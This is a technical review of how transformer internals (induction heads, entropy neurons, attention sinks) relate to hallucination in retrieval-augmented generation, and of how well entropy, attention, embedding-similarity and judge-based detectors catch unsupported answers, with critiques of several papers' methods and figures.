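Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the prompt and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions. Each head gives the tokens so far weights that sum to one, then adds a weighted blend of their information to the current vector. A feed-forward network then adjusts each vector separately, and many researchers regard these networks as the main store of facts learned in training. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector for the latest token and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

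An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. If token A came before token B earlier in the prompt and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes this as the work of two heads in different layers. Suppose the town guide contains the words "opened in 1910" and the model has so far written "It opened in":

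1. In an early layer, one head adds to each position some information about the token just before it. The vector for "1910" now carries a trace of "in".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the model's latest token, "in", with these traces. It gives most of its attention to the position with the matching trace, which is "1910".
3. The head adds information about "1910" to the current vector, and this raises the logit of 1910.

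Adding $b$ to that logit multiplies the odds of 1910 against any other token by $e^b$, so $k = e^b$ if nothing else changes. In the earlier example, the guide reduced entropy only if it multiplied the odds by more than 16, which requires $b$ to be above about 2.8.

This literal matching would fail if the answer used different words from the passage. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads in large models do more than copy literally.

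Researchers find induction heads by giving the model a random sequence of $L$ tokens twice in a row. Only copying can predict the second half, because the tokens are random. Each head's induction score is the average attention it gives to the correct next token in the first half:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \alpha_{L+j,\,j+1},$$

where $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the attention from position $t$ to position $i$. To check that such heads matter, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set their output to zero, an example of what researchers call ablation. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

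### How entropy neurons flatten the distribution

A neuron is a single unit of a feed-forward network. It multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the current vector. Most neurons in the last layer raise or lower particular logits. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a few exceptions, whose vectors are long but point in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. In GPT-2 Small, for example, this matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional space have almost no effect on the result.

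These entropy neurons act through the final rescaling step. In simplified form, that step is

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x} - \text{mean}(\mathbf{x})}{\text{standard deviation}(\mathbf{x})}.$$

Adding a large vector to $\mathbf{x}$ increases the standard deviation, which shrinks everything else in the vector, including the parts that determine the logits. If the standard deviation grows by a factor $s$, every difference between two logits shrinks by the same factor. The tokens keep the same ranking, but the distribution becomes flatter, as it would at a higher sampling temperature. A smaller standard deviation makes the distribution sharper.

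In the museum example, the odds after copying are $k/m$, and the rescaling changes them to $(k/m)^{1/s}$. The table uses $m = 4$, $k = 36$ and $s = 2$.

| | Odds of 1910 against 1902 | Probability of 1910 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Copying alone | 9 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Copying and rescaling | 3 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

With the rescaling, the model ends up less certain than it was without the guide, even though it now favors the guide's answer.

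Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by fixing each neuron's activation at its average value, first with the rescaling step working normally and then with its denominator frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the denominator did not significantly change the effect of fixing the activation. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, it removed much of that effect, and most of it for some of the six. They found similar neurons in several other models, the largest of which was Llama-2-7B.

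A further experiment tested copying directly by giving GPT-2 Small 100 inputs of 200 tokens, each made by repeating 100 tokens of ordinary text. The model became much more certain during the repeat, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their activation substantially. Preventing one neuron from rising above its earlier average reduced entropy by up to a further 70%, so copying activated a neuron that worked against the model's growing certainty. Ablating the main induction heads brought this neuron's activation back close to its level in the first half. But restraining two of the other neurons slightly increased entropy, so an "entropy neuron" does not always raise entropy. One possible reason is that a neuron's vector can partly cancel what is already in the ignored directions, which would shorten the total vector instead of lengthening it.

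### Does the same thing happen with retrieved passages?

Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) argue in *INTRYGUE* that copying from a passage makes entropy an unreliable measure of uncertainty in RAG. On their account, induction heads copy the right answer from the passage and raise the model's confidence, but they also activate entropy neurons, which lower it. Well-supported answers then look more uncertain than they should.

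The first part of the argument has good support. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about supplied texts, the researchers selected correct answers on which the induction heads were most active and replaced the output of the ten strongest heads with its average value. Both entropy and the loss on the correct answer rose sharply, much more than when they ablated ten random heads.

Ablating a few induction heads lowered the entropy neurons' activations in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but ablating random heads did not have the same effect. This extends the GPT-2 result from repeated text to answers based on passages.

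The remaining step is to show that the entropy neurons raise entropy in these answers. Bazarova and colleagues ablated 30 of them and, for comparison, 50 random neurons. Ablating the random neurons had no significant effect, but the text and graph give opposite results for the entropy neurons. In the text, the researchers report "a substantial increase in generation entropy", which would mean that the neurons had been lowering entropy. Their graph plots entropy before ablation minus entropy after it, and they describe the values as positive in the caption, so entropy fell. In the same caption, they write that the neurons inflate confidence, although their argument requires the neurons to inflate entropy. The definition of the plotted quantity is the clearest evidence, and on that reading the neurons do raise entropy.

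Even so, the first experiment limits how much the neurons can explain. Ablating the induction heads raised entropy, so copying lowered it overall, and the entropy neurons cancelled only part of that reduction. The cancellation would make entropy a worse detector only if it brought the entropy of supported answers close to that of unsupported ones. The researchers could test this directly by ablating the entropy neurons and checking whether the AUROC of entropy improves, but they do not report doing so. Entropy also worked reasonably well on CoQA, where they ran the main ablations. Average token entropy had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on five of the six models, including 0.83 on Mistral-7B.

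### Do entropy neurons suppress copying?

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) make the related claim that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. They gave five models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the next words matched the prompt, the model's internal knowledge or neither. They then fixed the entropy neurons at their average activations and checked whether the outputs changed.

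Only 1.0% of answers changed for Phi-1.5, 0.5% for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 0.3% for GPT-2 and 0.1% for Pythia-1.4B. These were still larger changes than the researchers got from at least 91 of 100 random sets of neurons. The table shows where the switches to the prompt's answer came from, with the average for random neurons in parentheses.

| Model | From internal knowledge to the prompt | From neither to the prompt |
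|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |

In Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, ablating the entropy neurons switched fewer answers from internal knowledge to the prompt than ablating random neurons did. Most of the new copying in these models came from cases where the model had given neither the prompt's answer nor the one from its internal knowledge. Only Mistral-7B, and to a small degree Phi-1.5, fit the idea that entropy neurons suppress copying from the passage in favor of internal knowledge.

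We should expect small numbers from the rescaling mechanism. Tighidet and colleagues always took the most probable token, and dividing every logit by the same number cannot change which token that is, so any switch must come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits. The experiment therefore has little bearing on Bazarova and colleagues' claim, which is about how certain the model is of an answer, not which answer it gives. The results also depend on the replacement value. When Tighidet and colleagues fixed the neurons at very high activations instead of average ones, 99.5% of Llama-3-8B's answers changed source, but such values may take the network far outside its normal operation.

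### SinkRate and the INTRYGUE score

To correct entropy, Bazarova and colleagues needed a measure of how active the induction heads are. They use the fact that a head with nothing to copy tends to rest its attention on an uninformative token, such as the first token or a punctuation mark. Researchers call this an attention sink. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the SinkRate of a head is roughly

$$s = \max_j \frac{1}{w_j}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{answer}} \alpha_{i,j},$$

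where $w_j$ is the number of answer tokens that can attend to position $j$. It is the highest average attention that any one position receives. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the same line break throughout a four-token answer, its SinkRate is 0.9. If it instead puts 0.8 on a different word of the passage each time, no word averages more than 0.2.

The INTRYGUE score multiplies a summary of the SinkRates $s_i$ by a summary of the token entropies $e_t$:

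$$\text{INTRYGUE} = f(s_1,\dots,s_k)\cdot g(e_1,\dots,e_n).$$

One version of the score uses the lowest SinkRate and the highest token entropy, and the other uses the average of each. A high score indicates risk. The next table applies the idea to the year in the museum answers, with invented probabilities and SinkRates. Any remaining probability goes to one other year.

| Passage and answer | Probability of the year | Entropy (nats) | SinkRate | Product |
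|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town guide, 1910 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Town guide, 1910, when the model is torn | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Roof repairs, 1902 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Roof repairs, 1902, when the model is nearly certain | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Entropy alone ranks the uncertain but supported answer as the riskiest of the four. The product corrects this by ranking the unsupported answer with a probability of 0.80 highest. But it still gives the last case a low risk score, because multiplying a very low entropy by 0.9 leaves it very low.

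SinkRate also has a weakness with short answers. If the whole answer is "1910", a head that puts 0.8 of its attention on that year in the passage gets a SinkRate of 0.8, just as it would if that attention were on a comma. Many CoQA answers are this short, with medians of two to five words. Bazarova and colleagues instead attribute their smaller gains on CoQA to yes/no answers, because "yes" and "no" are seldom copied from the passage. With Llama-3.1-8B, INTRYGUE wrongly flagged 43% of the good yes/no answers, compared with 31% for average entropy.

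On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, whose questions come from a collection called MS MARCO, the first version of the score had these AUROCs:

| Score | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MaxProb (based on the answer's probability) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Lowest SinkRate alone | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| INTRYGUE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

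The improvement over entropy is substantial, from 0.67 to 0.77 for Mistral-7B, but the improvement over SinkRate alone is only 0.01 to 0.04, which is within the variation between runs. So most of the gain could come from adding information about attention to the passage, whether or not entropy neurons distort the entropy. On CoQA, where the version with averages worked best, that version scored within 0.01 of average token entropy on at least five of the six models.

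Answer length may also contribute. Bazarova and colleagues tried a rule that uses one version of the score for short answers and the other for long ones. For Mistral-7B on the RAGTruth questions, this rule reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.77 and 0.71 for the two versions separately. The versions are on different scales, since the highest entropy in an answer is always at least as large as the average. Switching between them by length can therefore raise the scores of long answers relative to short ones, or the reverse, and length by itself is associated with hallucination in RAGTruth.

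As further evidence of false alarms, the researchers cite CoQA answers that maximum entropy flagged and SinkRate did not. For Qwen3-8B, only 8.1% of these answers contained hallucinations, compared with 14.6% of all its CoQA answers. Random flags would also seldom be right at that base rate, but entropy still failed on this group because the answers it flagged were no more likely than average to contain hallucinations. These figures do not show that induction heads caused the failure.

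Developers can use the score only with models that expose their attention weights, which most commercial systems don't. Bazarova and colleagues also warn that it measures faithfulness, not factuality.

### Measuring the passage and internal knowledge separately

In an earlier approach, *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) try to measure how much the passage and the model's internal knowledge each contributed, using a separate score for each instead of entropy.

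One method computes a passage score and an internal-knowledge score for each answer token. For the passage score, it finds the 10% of passage tokens that an attention head attends to most while the model produces the answer token. It averages their final-layer vectors and computes the cosine similarity between that average and the answer token's vector. A high value suggests that the model used what the head attended to. For the internal-knowledge score, the method uses the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to convert the vectors just before and just after a feed-forward network into probabilities over the vocabulary. The score is the difference between the two distributions, and a large difference suggests that the feed-forward network added a lot of stored knowledge. The final score for each token is a weighted sum of the internal-knowledge scores minus a weighted sum of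 the passage scores, over layers and heads chosen for their link to hallucination.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher passage scores on faithful answers than on hallucinated ones. Later feed-forward networks also added more on hallucinated answers. Sun and colleagues found that heads seldom missed the relevant text altogether. More often, the model lost the information after a head had attended to it. This limits any score based on attention alone, including SinkRate, because a model can attend to the right words and still give an answer that doesn't reflect them.

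The method had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82 on RAGTruth across three Llama models, well above perplexity and entropy. But for both perplexity and length-normalized entropy, the published results for Llama-2-7B match those for Llama-2-13B to four decimal places on every measure. Two different models would not produce identical results, so at least one set of these comparisons must be wrong. *SEReDeEP (2025)* later replaced both parts of the method with estimates of semantic entropy that small classifiers compute from the model's internal vectors.

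Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, avoid having to choose particular heads and layers. To measure use of the passage, they compute the model's next-token probabilities twice, once with the retrieved passage and once with a random one. If the two distributions are far apart, the passage made a difference. They measure the distance with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the embeddings of the likely tokens. With the version they use, it simplifies to

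$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the probability-weighted averages of the token embeddings, each scaled to length 1, with the real and the random passage.

This formula measures how much the passage changed the prediction. If the model already gives 1902 with a random passage and the retrieved page confirms 1902, the distance is zero even though the answer is faithful. The distance is also small when the competing answers have similar embeddings. If the passage switches the prediction completely from 1902 to 1910 and the embeddings of the two years have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the distance is 0.1. Yeh and colleagues assume that the task needs outside information and that the passages supply it, which makes the first problem less common.

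Their measure of internal knowledge uses the logit lens at every layer. Let $p_l$ be the probability that layer $l$ gives to the token that ends up most probable, $p_L$ that token's final probability, and $H_l$ the entropy of the distribution at layer $l$. The score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\big(1 - \min\{p_l/p_L,\,1\}\big)\,l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l/H_l}.$$

The numerator is large when the final token becomes probable only in late layers, which Yeh and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model is adding internal knowledge. In a four-layer model with a final probability of 0.8 and an entropy of 2 nats at each earlier layer, $R$ is 0.17 if the token's probability in the first three layers is 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, and 1.5 if it is 0, 0 and 0.4. A late attention head that copied 1910 from the passage would also raise $R$, so the measure doesn't fully separate internal knowledge from copying.

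$R$ is also partly an entropy score, since doubling the entropy at every layer doubles $R$. When Yeh and colleagues kept only the entropy part of the formula, the AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.843 for Llama-2-13B and 0.768 for Llama-3-8B, close to the full version's 0.855 and 0.770. But on Mistral-7B it fell from 0.768 to 0.672. Part of the method's success therefore comes from uncertainty in the intermediate layers, although it was designed to look beyond the model's uncertainty.

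Each token's combined risk is $\tfrac{1}{2}R - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{E}$, after a small adjustment to $R$ for answer tokens that were not the most probable choice. The answer's score is the average over its tokens. Before using this score, Yeh and colleagues checked that its two parts behaved as intended. The passage score was higher with documents than without, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. The internal-knowledge score was higher without documents, and higher for descriptions of businesses than for summaries. All the differences were statistically significant in all four models, but with more than 65,000 tokens even tiny differences would be. The smallest $t$-statistic reported for the passage score, 6.21, corresponds to a difference of 0.05 standard deviations if that many tokens are split into two equal groups. The comparisons with and without documents gave much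 larger $t$-statistics, from 73 to 109.

The table compares AUROCs on RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, a set of questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia sentences.

| Dataset and model | Length-normalized entropy | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.696 | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.768 | 0.806 | 0.857 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.707 | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.761 | 0.762 | 0.769 |
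| HalluRAG, Llama-2-7B | 0.910 | 0.677 | 0.915 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-2-13B | 0.783 | 0.765 | 0.917 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral-7B | 0.919 | 0.787 | 0.990 |

On RAGTruth, LUMINA leads clearly for Llama-2-13B and slightly for Mistral-7B. The HalluRAG figures are less reliable than they look, because the published precision and recall values imply only 79 answers per model, of which 20, 12 and 10 contained hallucinations. Mistral-7B's score of 0.990 was therefore calculated with only ten hallucinated answers. When Bazarova and colleagues ran LUMINA on CoQA, it did worse than average token entropy on at least five of the six models, for example scoring 0.78 against 0.83 on Mistral-7B.

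Yeh and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort 100 of LUMINA's errors on RAGTruth. GPT-5 attributed 24% of the false alarms to poor passages, which had led models to reply that they could not answer or to fall back on internal knowledge. Of the missed hallucinations, 64% were in summaries that mostly followed the source. Most tokens in such a summary have a high passage score, so the few with low scores have little effect on the average.

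### Does attention "lock" as passages accumulate?

Induction heads and the scores built on them concern a fixed prompt. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead added text to prompts with TruthfulQA questions over 15 rounds and tracked what changed inside six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one series the added snippets were relevant and mostly accurate, with a few subtle errors, and in the other they were irrelevant or misleading.

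After each round, the researchers compared the model's final hidden vector with the one it had produced without any added text. They also measured the change in attention entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its attention over the prompt and is distinct from the entropy of its answers. They compared the attention patterns before and after using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which settled at about 0.69, and a rank correlation, which settled near zero. Wei and colleagues call this an "attention-locking" threshold, beyond which hallucinations become resistant to correction.

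But 0.69 is the largest value the JS divergence can take with natural logarithms ($\ln 2 \approx 0.693$), and it reaches that value whenever two distributions have no overlap. The researchers made this almost inevitable when they compared prompts of different lengths, because they padded the shorter attention list with near-zero values to match the longer one. Attention to any position beyond the end of the original prompt then counts as a complete mismatch.

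Suppose that the model's attention keeps exactly the same proportions over the original positions, but that those positions now receive only a share $q$ of the total. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2\ln 2 + q\ln q - (1+q)\ln(1+q)\big].$$

| Share of attention on the original positions | JS divergence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 |
| 0.01 | 0.665 |
| 0.001 | 0.689 |

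The divergence approaches its maximum as the prompt gets longer, even without any locking. The result is less informative still if the added text comes before the question, because the question's tokens then move to new positions and unchanged attention to them also counts as a mismatch.

The published values fit this explanation. The divergence was already between 0.67 and 0.68 after the first round and ended at 0.691 or 0.692 in every model. From the third round on, the rank correlations for the two Qwen models matched to four decimal places wherever both appear, as did those for the two Falcon models. Models in the same family tokenize text the same way, so their prompts have the same length, but their attention patterns should differ. The two measures therefore seem to depend mostly on prompt length.

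Attention entropy also tends to rise with prompt length because there are more tokens to attend to. In Llama-3-8B with relevant snippets, the increase over the baseline grew from 0.62 nats after the first round to 1.46 after the last. If attention were spread evenly, making the prompt 2.3 times as long would produce the same growth. The comparison of hidden vectors is the most useful of the four measures because padding does not affect it, but it shows no consistent trend. With irrelevant snippets, the distance from the baseline in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 0.139 in the first round to 0.063 in the ninth.

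The hallucination rates had little room to rise, because after one round they were already 78% to 90% with relevant snippets and 88% to 96% with irrelevant ones. These ranges cover only the models for which Wei and colleagues' figures are legible in both series. The detector flags an answer if any of three checks fails, and one check fails whenever the answer contains a name or number missing from the reference answers, so a correct answer that adds a true name or number would count as a hallucination.

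The detector also seems to have scored more than the answers. By the seventh round, the average similarity between output and reference was 0.8228 with relevant snippets and 0.8119 with irrelevant ones, for every model with a reported value. Six different models are unlikely to produce answers with identical averages, but the averages could match if the scored text included the added snippets, which were the same for all six. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B have identical results on all ten measures in rounds 7 and 15.

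Wei and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.66 between the convergence of the attention measures and how correctable the hallucinations were. They do not describe a procedure for giving the models corrections, so the experiment does not establish that a hallucination becomes harder to correct at 0.69.

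## Why embedding similarity misses small factual errors

Unlike scores based on attention weights or internal vectors, passage similarity doesn't require access to the model's internals. A developer can compute it from the finished answer and the retrieved text, so it works with any commercial system. But suppose the town guide gives 1910 as the opening year and the model answers "It opened in 1902". That sentence has nearly the same embedding as "It opened in 1910", so the unsupported answer can score almost as close to the guide as the supported one.

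Hoche and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite 1,000 answers so that only the deciding fact changed. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and rewritten answers was 0.91. That is an angle of about 24 degrees, and the angles from the two answers to any passage can differ by at most that much. The angle can be smaller for longer texts. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), inserting "not" into a sentence of more than 40 words gave a cosine of 0.98, or about 11 degrees.

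Embedding models are particularly weak with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200. Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, for example 220 and 180. The correct answer was closer to the question 54% of the time on average, and 50% of the time, the same as chance, for four-digit integers. The museum question may be somewhat easier, because the test excluded dates and judging whether 220 exceeds 200 is harder than matching 1910 with 1910. However, *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that most models place numbers by shared digits more than by value, and 1902 and 1910 share their first two digits.

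### Wording can matter more than the fact

A score could still work if a wrong year consistently moved an answer a little further from the passage. The difficulty is that harmless changes of wording often move it more. Suppose the guide contains the sentence "The museum opened in 1910":

| Answer | Supported? | Words shared with the guide's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1902 | No | 4 of 6 distinct words |
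| Visitors were first admitted in 1910 | Yes | 2 of 9 distinct words |

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found this problem in a working system that used cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its original meaning. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning in the audit. In one case, "withhold the study drug" had become "administer the study drug", with a cosine similarity of 0.96. For changes to quantities or units, the AUROC was 0.160 on one set of examples and 0.067 on another, because faithful rewordings usually moved the embedding further than wrong quantities did.

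Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, and the two best encoders then had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. These tests used only ten pairs of each kind, but they suggest that some embeddings contain information about the deciding fact and that differences in wording normally obscure it. Even an encoder trained to be sensitive to facts and insensitive to style, described in *Focus On Facts* (2026), ranked the faithful text first in only 29% of hard cases.

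A simpler remedy is to compare the numbers directly. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds such a check to embedding similarity. With $N(s)$ for the numbers in a piece of the answer and $N(e)$ for those in the matching evidence,

$$\mathrm{Con}(s,e) = \frac{|N(s) \cap N(e)|}{|N(s) \cup N(e)|}.$$

"1910" scores 1 against the guide's sentence, and "1902" scores 0. But if the evidence also mentioned a renovation in 1935, both 1910 and 1935 would score 0.5, because the formula does not account for what each number refers to.

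### Three scores and a conformal threshold

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested how many false alarms similarity scores produce when a detector must catch nearly all hallucinations. The detector averages three scores for an answer $r$ and retrieved documents $d$, and a higher value means more risk.

The first is an embedding score, one minus the cosine similarity between the answer and the closest document:

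$$S_{\text{emb}} = 1 - \max_d \cos(\phi(r), \phi(d)).$$

The second uses an entailment model. For each sentence $r_j$ of the answer, it takes the highest probability that any document entails the sentence, and it bases the score on the least supported sentence:

$$S_{\text{ent}} = 1 - \min_j \max_d P(\text{entails} \mid d, r_j).$$

The third is the share of the answer's content words or word pieces whose closest match in the documents has a similarity below 0.3. If a guide gives 1910, an answer of "1902" would probably still pass this check.

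Sinha set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a method that guarantees an error rate without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. Suppose a developer has 99 known hallucinations and is willing to miss 5% of new ones. The developer sorts the 99 scores and uses the fifth lowest as the threshold. A new hallucination of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it escapes only if it takes one of the five lowest. The chance of a miss is therefore 5%. In general, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of $n$ scores, where $k = \alpha(n+1)$ and $\alpha$ is the acceptable miss rate. (Sinha rounds $k$ up, although the guarantee strictly requires rounding down. With about 600 examples, this costs less than 0.2 percentage points.)

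The guarantee fails if new hallucinations differ from the old ones. It also covers only hallucinations, because the procedure uses no faithful answers. The false-alarm rate is the share of faithful answers that score at or above the threshold. The developer can lower that rate only by accepting more misses or finding a better score.

| Dataset | Source of the errors | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
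|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, told to write wrong answers | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Ordinary answers from six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

Swapped answers are easy to catch because they are usually about something else entirely. Their average risk score was 0.493, compared with 0.110 for faithful answers, and the two sets of scores did not overlap. The threshold was 0.474 on this dataset but 0.060 on HaluEval. If the scores of HaluEval's hallucinations followed a bell curve with their published mean and spread, a threshold of 0.474 would catch only about 16% of them. A developer who calibrated on swapped answers would therefore get a misleading guarantee.

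### What a high false-alarm rate means

Sinha concludes that embeddings cannot distinguish real hallucinations from faithful answers. But even a useful score can produce many false alarms when it has to catch 95% of errors. In the next table, the scores of faithful and hallucinated answers are assumed to follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | False alarms when the score catches 95% of hallucinations |
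|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% |
| 0.60 | 90% |
| 0.70 | 82% |
| 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

By the same calculation, the WikiBio result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90, which would be good for a hallucination detector. That estimate is very rough because only about 19 of the 238 biographies were faithful. The RAGTruth result corresponds to about 0.62, based on 65 faithful answers. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 77% to 94.5%, so the score may be no better than guessing. Semantic drift was also close to guessing on RAGTruth, although it beat perplexity in some single-passage settings.

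On HaluEval the detector did worse than guessing. A random score would flag equal shares of faithful and hallucinated answers, but this one flagged a larger share of the faithful ones at every setting Sinha tried. When it caught 80.6% of the hallucinations, it also flagged 90.2% of the faithful answers, so hallucinations were about twice as likely to go unflagged (19.4% against 9.8%).

Hallucinations have a higher average score than faithful texts on both datasets, at 0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio and 0.332 against 0.302 on HaluEval. This contradicts Sinha's statement that the direction of the score is reversed on WikiBio compared with HaluEval. The gap is only smaller on HaluEval, and a group of hallucinations with very low scores could account for the poor results at strict thresholds.

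The supposed reversal matters because Sinha uses it to argue that GPT-3's inventions moved the text away from its source, whereas newer models trained on human feedback make plausible errors that embeddings miss. Sinha inspected 30 examples from each dataset and found that 73% of the WikiBio errors were invented biographical facts, while 87% of the HaluEval errors were subtle rewordings or faulty inferences. This supports part of the argument, but the datasets also differ in task, answer length and how the errors arose, so the comparison doesn't show that better models make embedding-based detection harder.

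### Why HaluEval is a poor test

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) produced the question-answering errors in *HaluEval* on purpose, although Sinha describes the dataset's errors as real ChatGPT hallucinations, in contrast to the synthetic swapped answers. They gave ChatGPT a question, its correct answer and the relevant knowledge, and told it to write a plausible wrong answer. ChatGPT wrote two versions in different ways and then chose the more plausible one. In one example, the correct answer is "Conservative" and the hallucinated one is "Labour Party".

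These errors are easy to detect from the answers alone. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) reports that choosing the shorter of the two answers identifies the correct one 95.9% of the time. The wrong answers are 11.6 tokens longer on average. People wrote the correct answers, and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. A classifier that used only the words in each answer, without the question or the knowledge, reached an AUROC of 0.966. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer.

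A detector can therefore succeed on HaluEval without checking any facts, and the same flaw could make a passage-based score fail. A full sentence that repeats words from the passage will often be closer to the passage than a correct answer of one or two words. The entailment score has a similar problem because its formula leaves out the question, and a document cannot entail "Conservative" on its own because the word is not a claim. These problems would explain why so many correct answers received high risk scores, although Sinha did not test this explanation by comparing answers of similar length.

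### Comparing the detector with a language-model judge

Sinha also tried several other methods on HaluEval:

| Method | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% |
| BGE reranker, which processes both texts together | 94.9% | 99% |
| Attention comparison in the style of ReDeEP | 98.6% | 100% |
| Ensemble of two entailment models | 93.2% | 57% |
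| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 67.0% | 7% |

The attention comparison is not a fair test of ReDeEP because it compares the answer's attention to the document with its attention to itself, and leaves out ReDeEP's estimates of what the passage and the model's internal knowledge each contributed.

Sinha groups the entailment ensemble with the methods that failed, but it did much better than the embeddings. At a similar catch rate, its false-alarm rate (interval 46% to 68%) was far below theirs. Entailment models seem to recover information that is lost in the distance between separate embeddings. The choice of model and setup also matters a lot, since Sinha's own entailment score had a 100% false-alarm rate.

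The judge had few false alarms but missed a third of the hallucinations. Its threshold was not set to catch 95% of them, so its 7% false alarm rate is not directly comparable to the embedding-based detector's 100%. Sinha estimates that the embedding-based detector would still have a false alarm rate of about 78% if it caught 67% of the hallucinations, so the judge was clearly better than that detector. Its advantage over the entailment ensemble is less certain. Under the bell-curve assumption above, the judge's result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91 and the ensemble's to about 0.82.

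This part of the study used 200 examples, and an appendix gives the judge's false-alarm rate as 11% instead of 7%. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, although parts of the paper call it GPT-4, and newer models have long since overtaken it. If only 50 of every 1,000 answers were hallucinated, the judge would catch 34 of them but raise about 67 false alarms, even at the 7% rate.

### The Semantic Grounding Index

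Marin (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, proposes using distance differently, by comparing the answer with both the question and the passage. If $\theta(a,b)$ is the angle between two embeddings, the index for an answer $r$, question $q$ and passage $c$ is

$$\mathrm{SGI} = \frac{\theta(r,q)}{\theta(r,c)}.$$

A value above 1 means the answer is closer to the passage than to the question. Marin's hypothesis, called semantic laziness, is that when a model fails to use the passage, its answer tends to stay close to the question.

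The index should work better when the question and passage are far apart. The three angles obey the triangle inequality, which gives

$$\left|\frac{\theta(q,c)}{\theta(r,c)} - 1\right| \le \mathrm{SGI} \le \frac{\theta(q,c)}{\theta(r,c)} + 1.$$

Suppose the answer is 60 degrees from the passage. The index must then lie between 0.67 and 1.33 if the question is 20 degrees from the passage, and between 0.33 and 2.33 if the question is 80 degrees away. With the wider range, good and bad answers can differ more in score, though they won't necessarily do so.

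On 5,000 HaluEval examples, the index had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.82 with five encoders. The AUROC was 0.72 in the third of cases where question and passage were closest and 0.83 in the third where they were furthest apart, as expected from the geometry. It was also higher for long answers (0.89) than for short ones (0.77).

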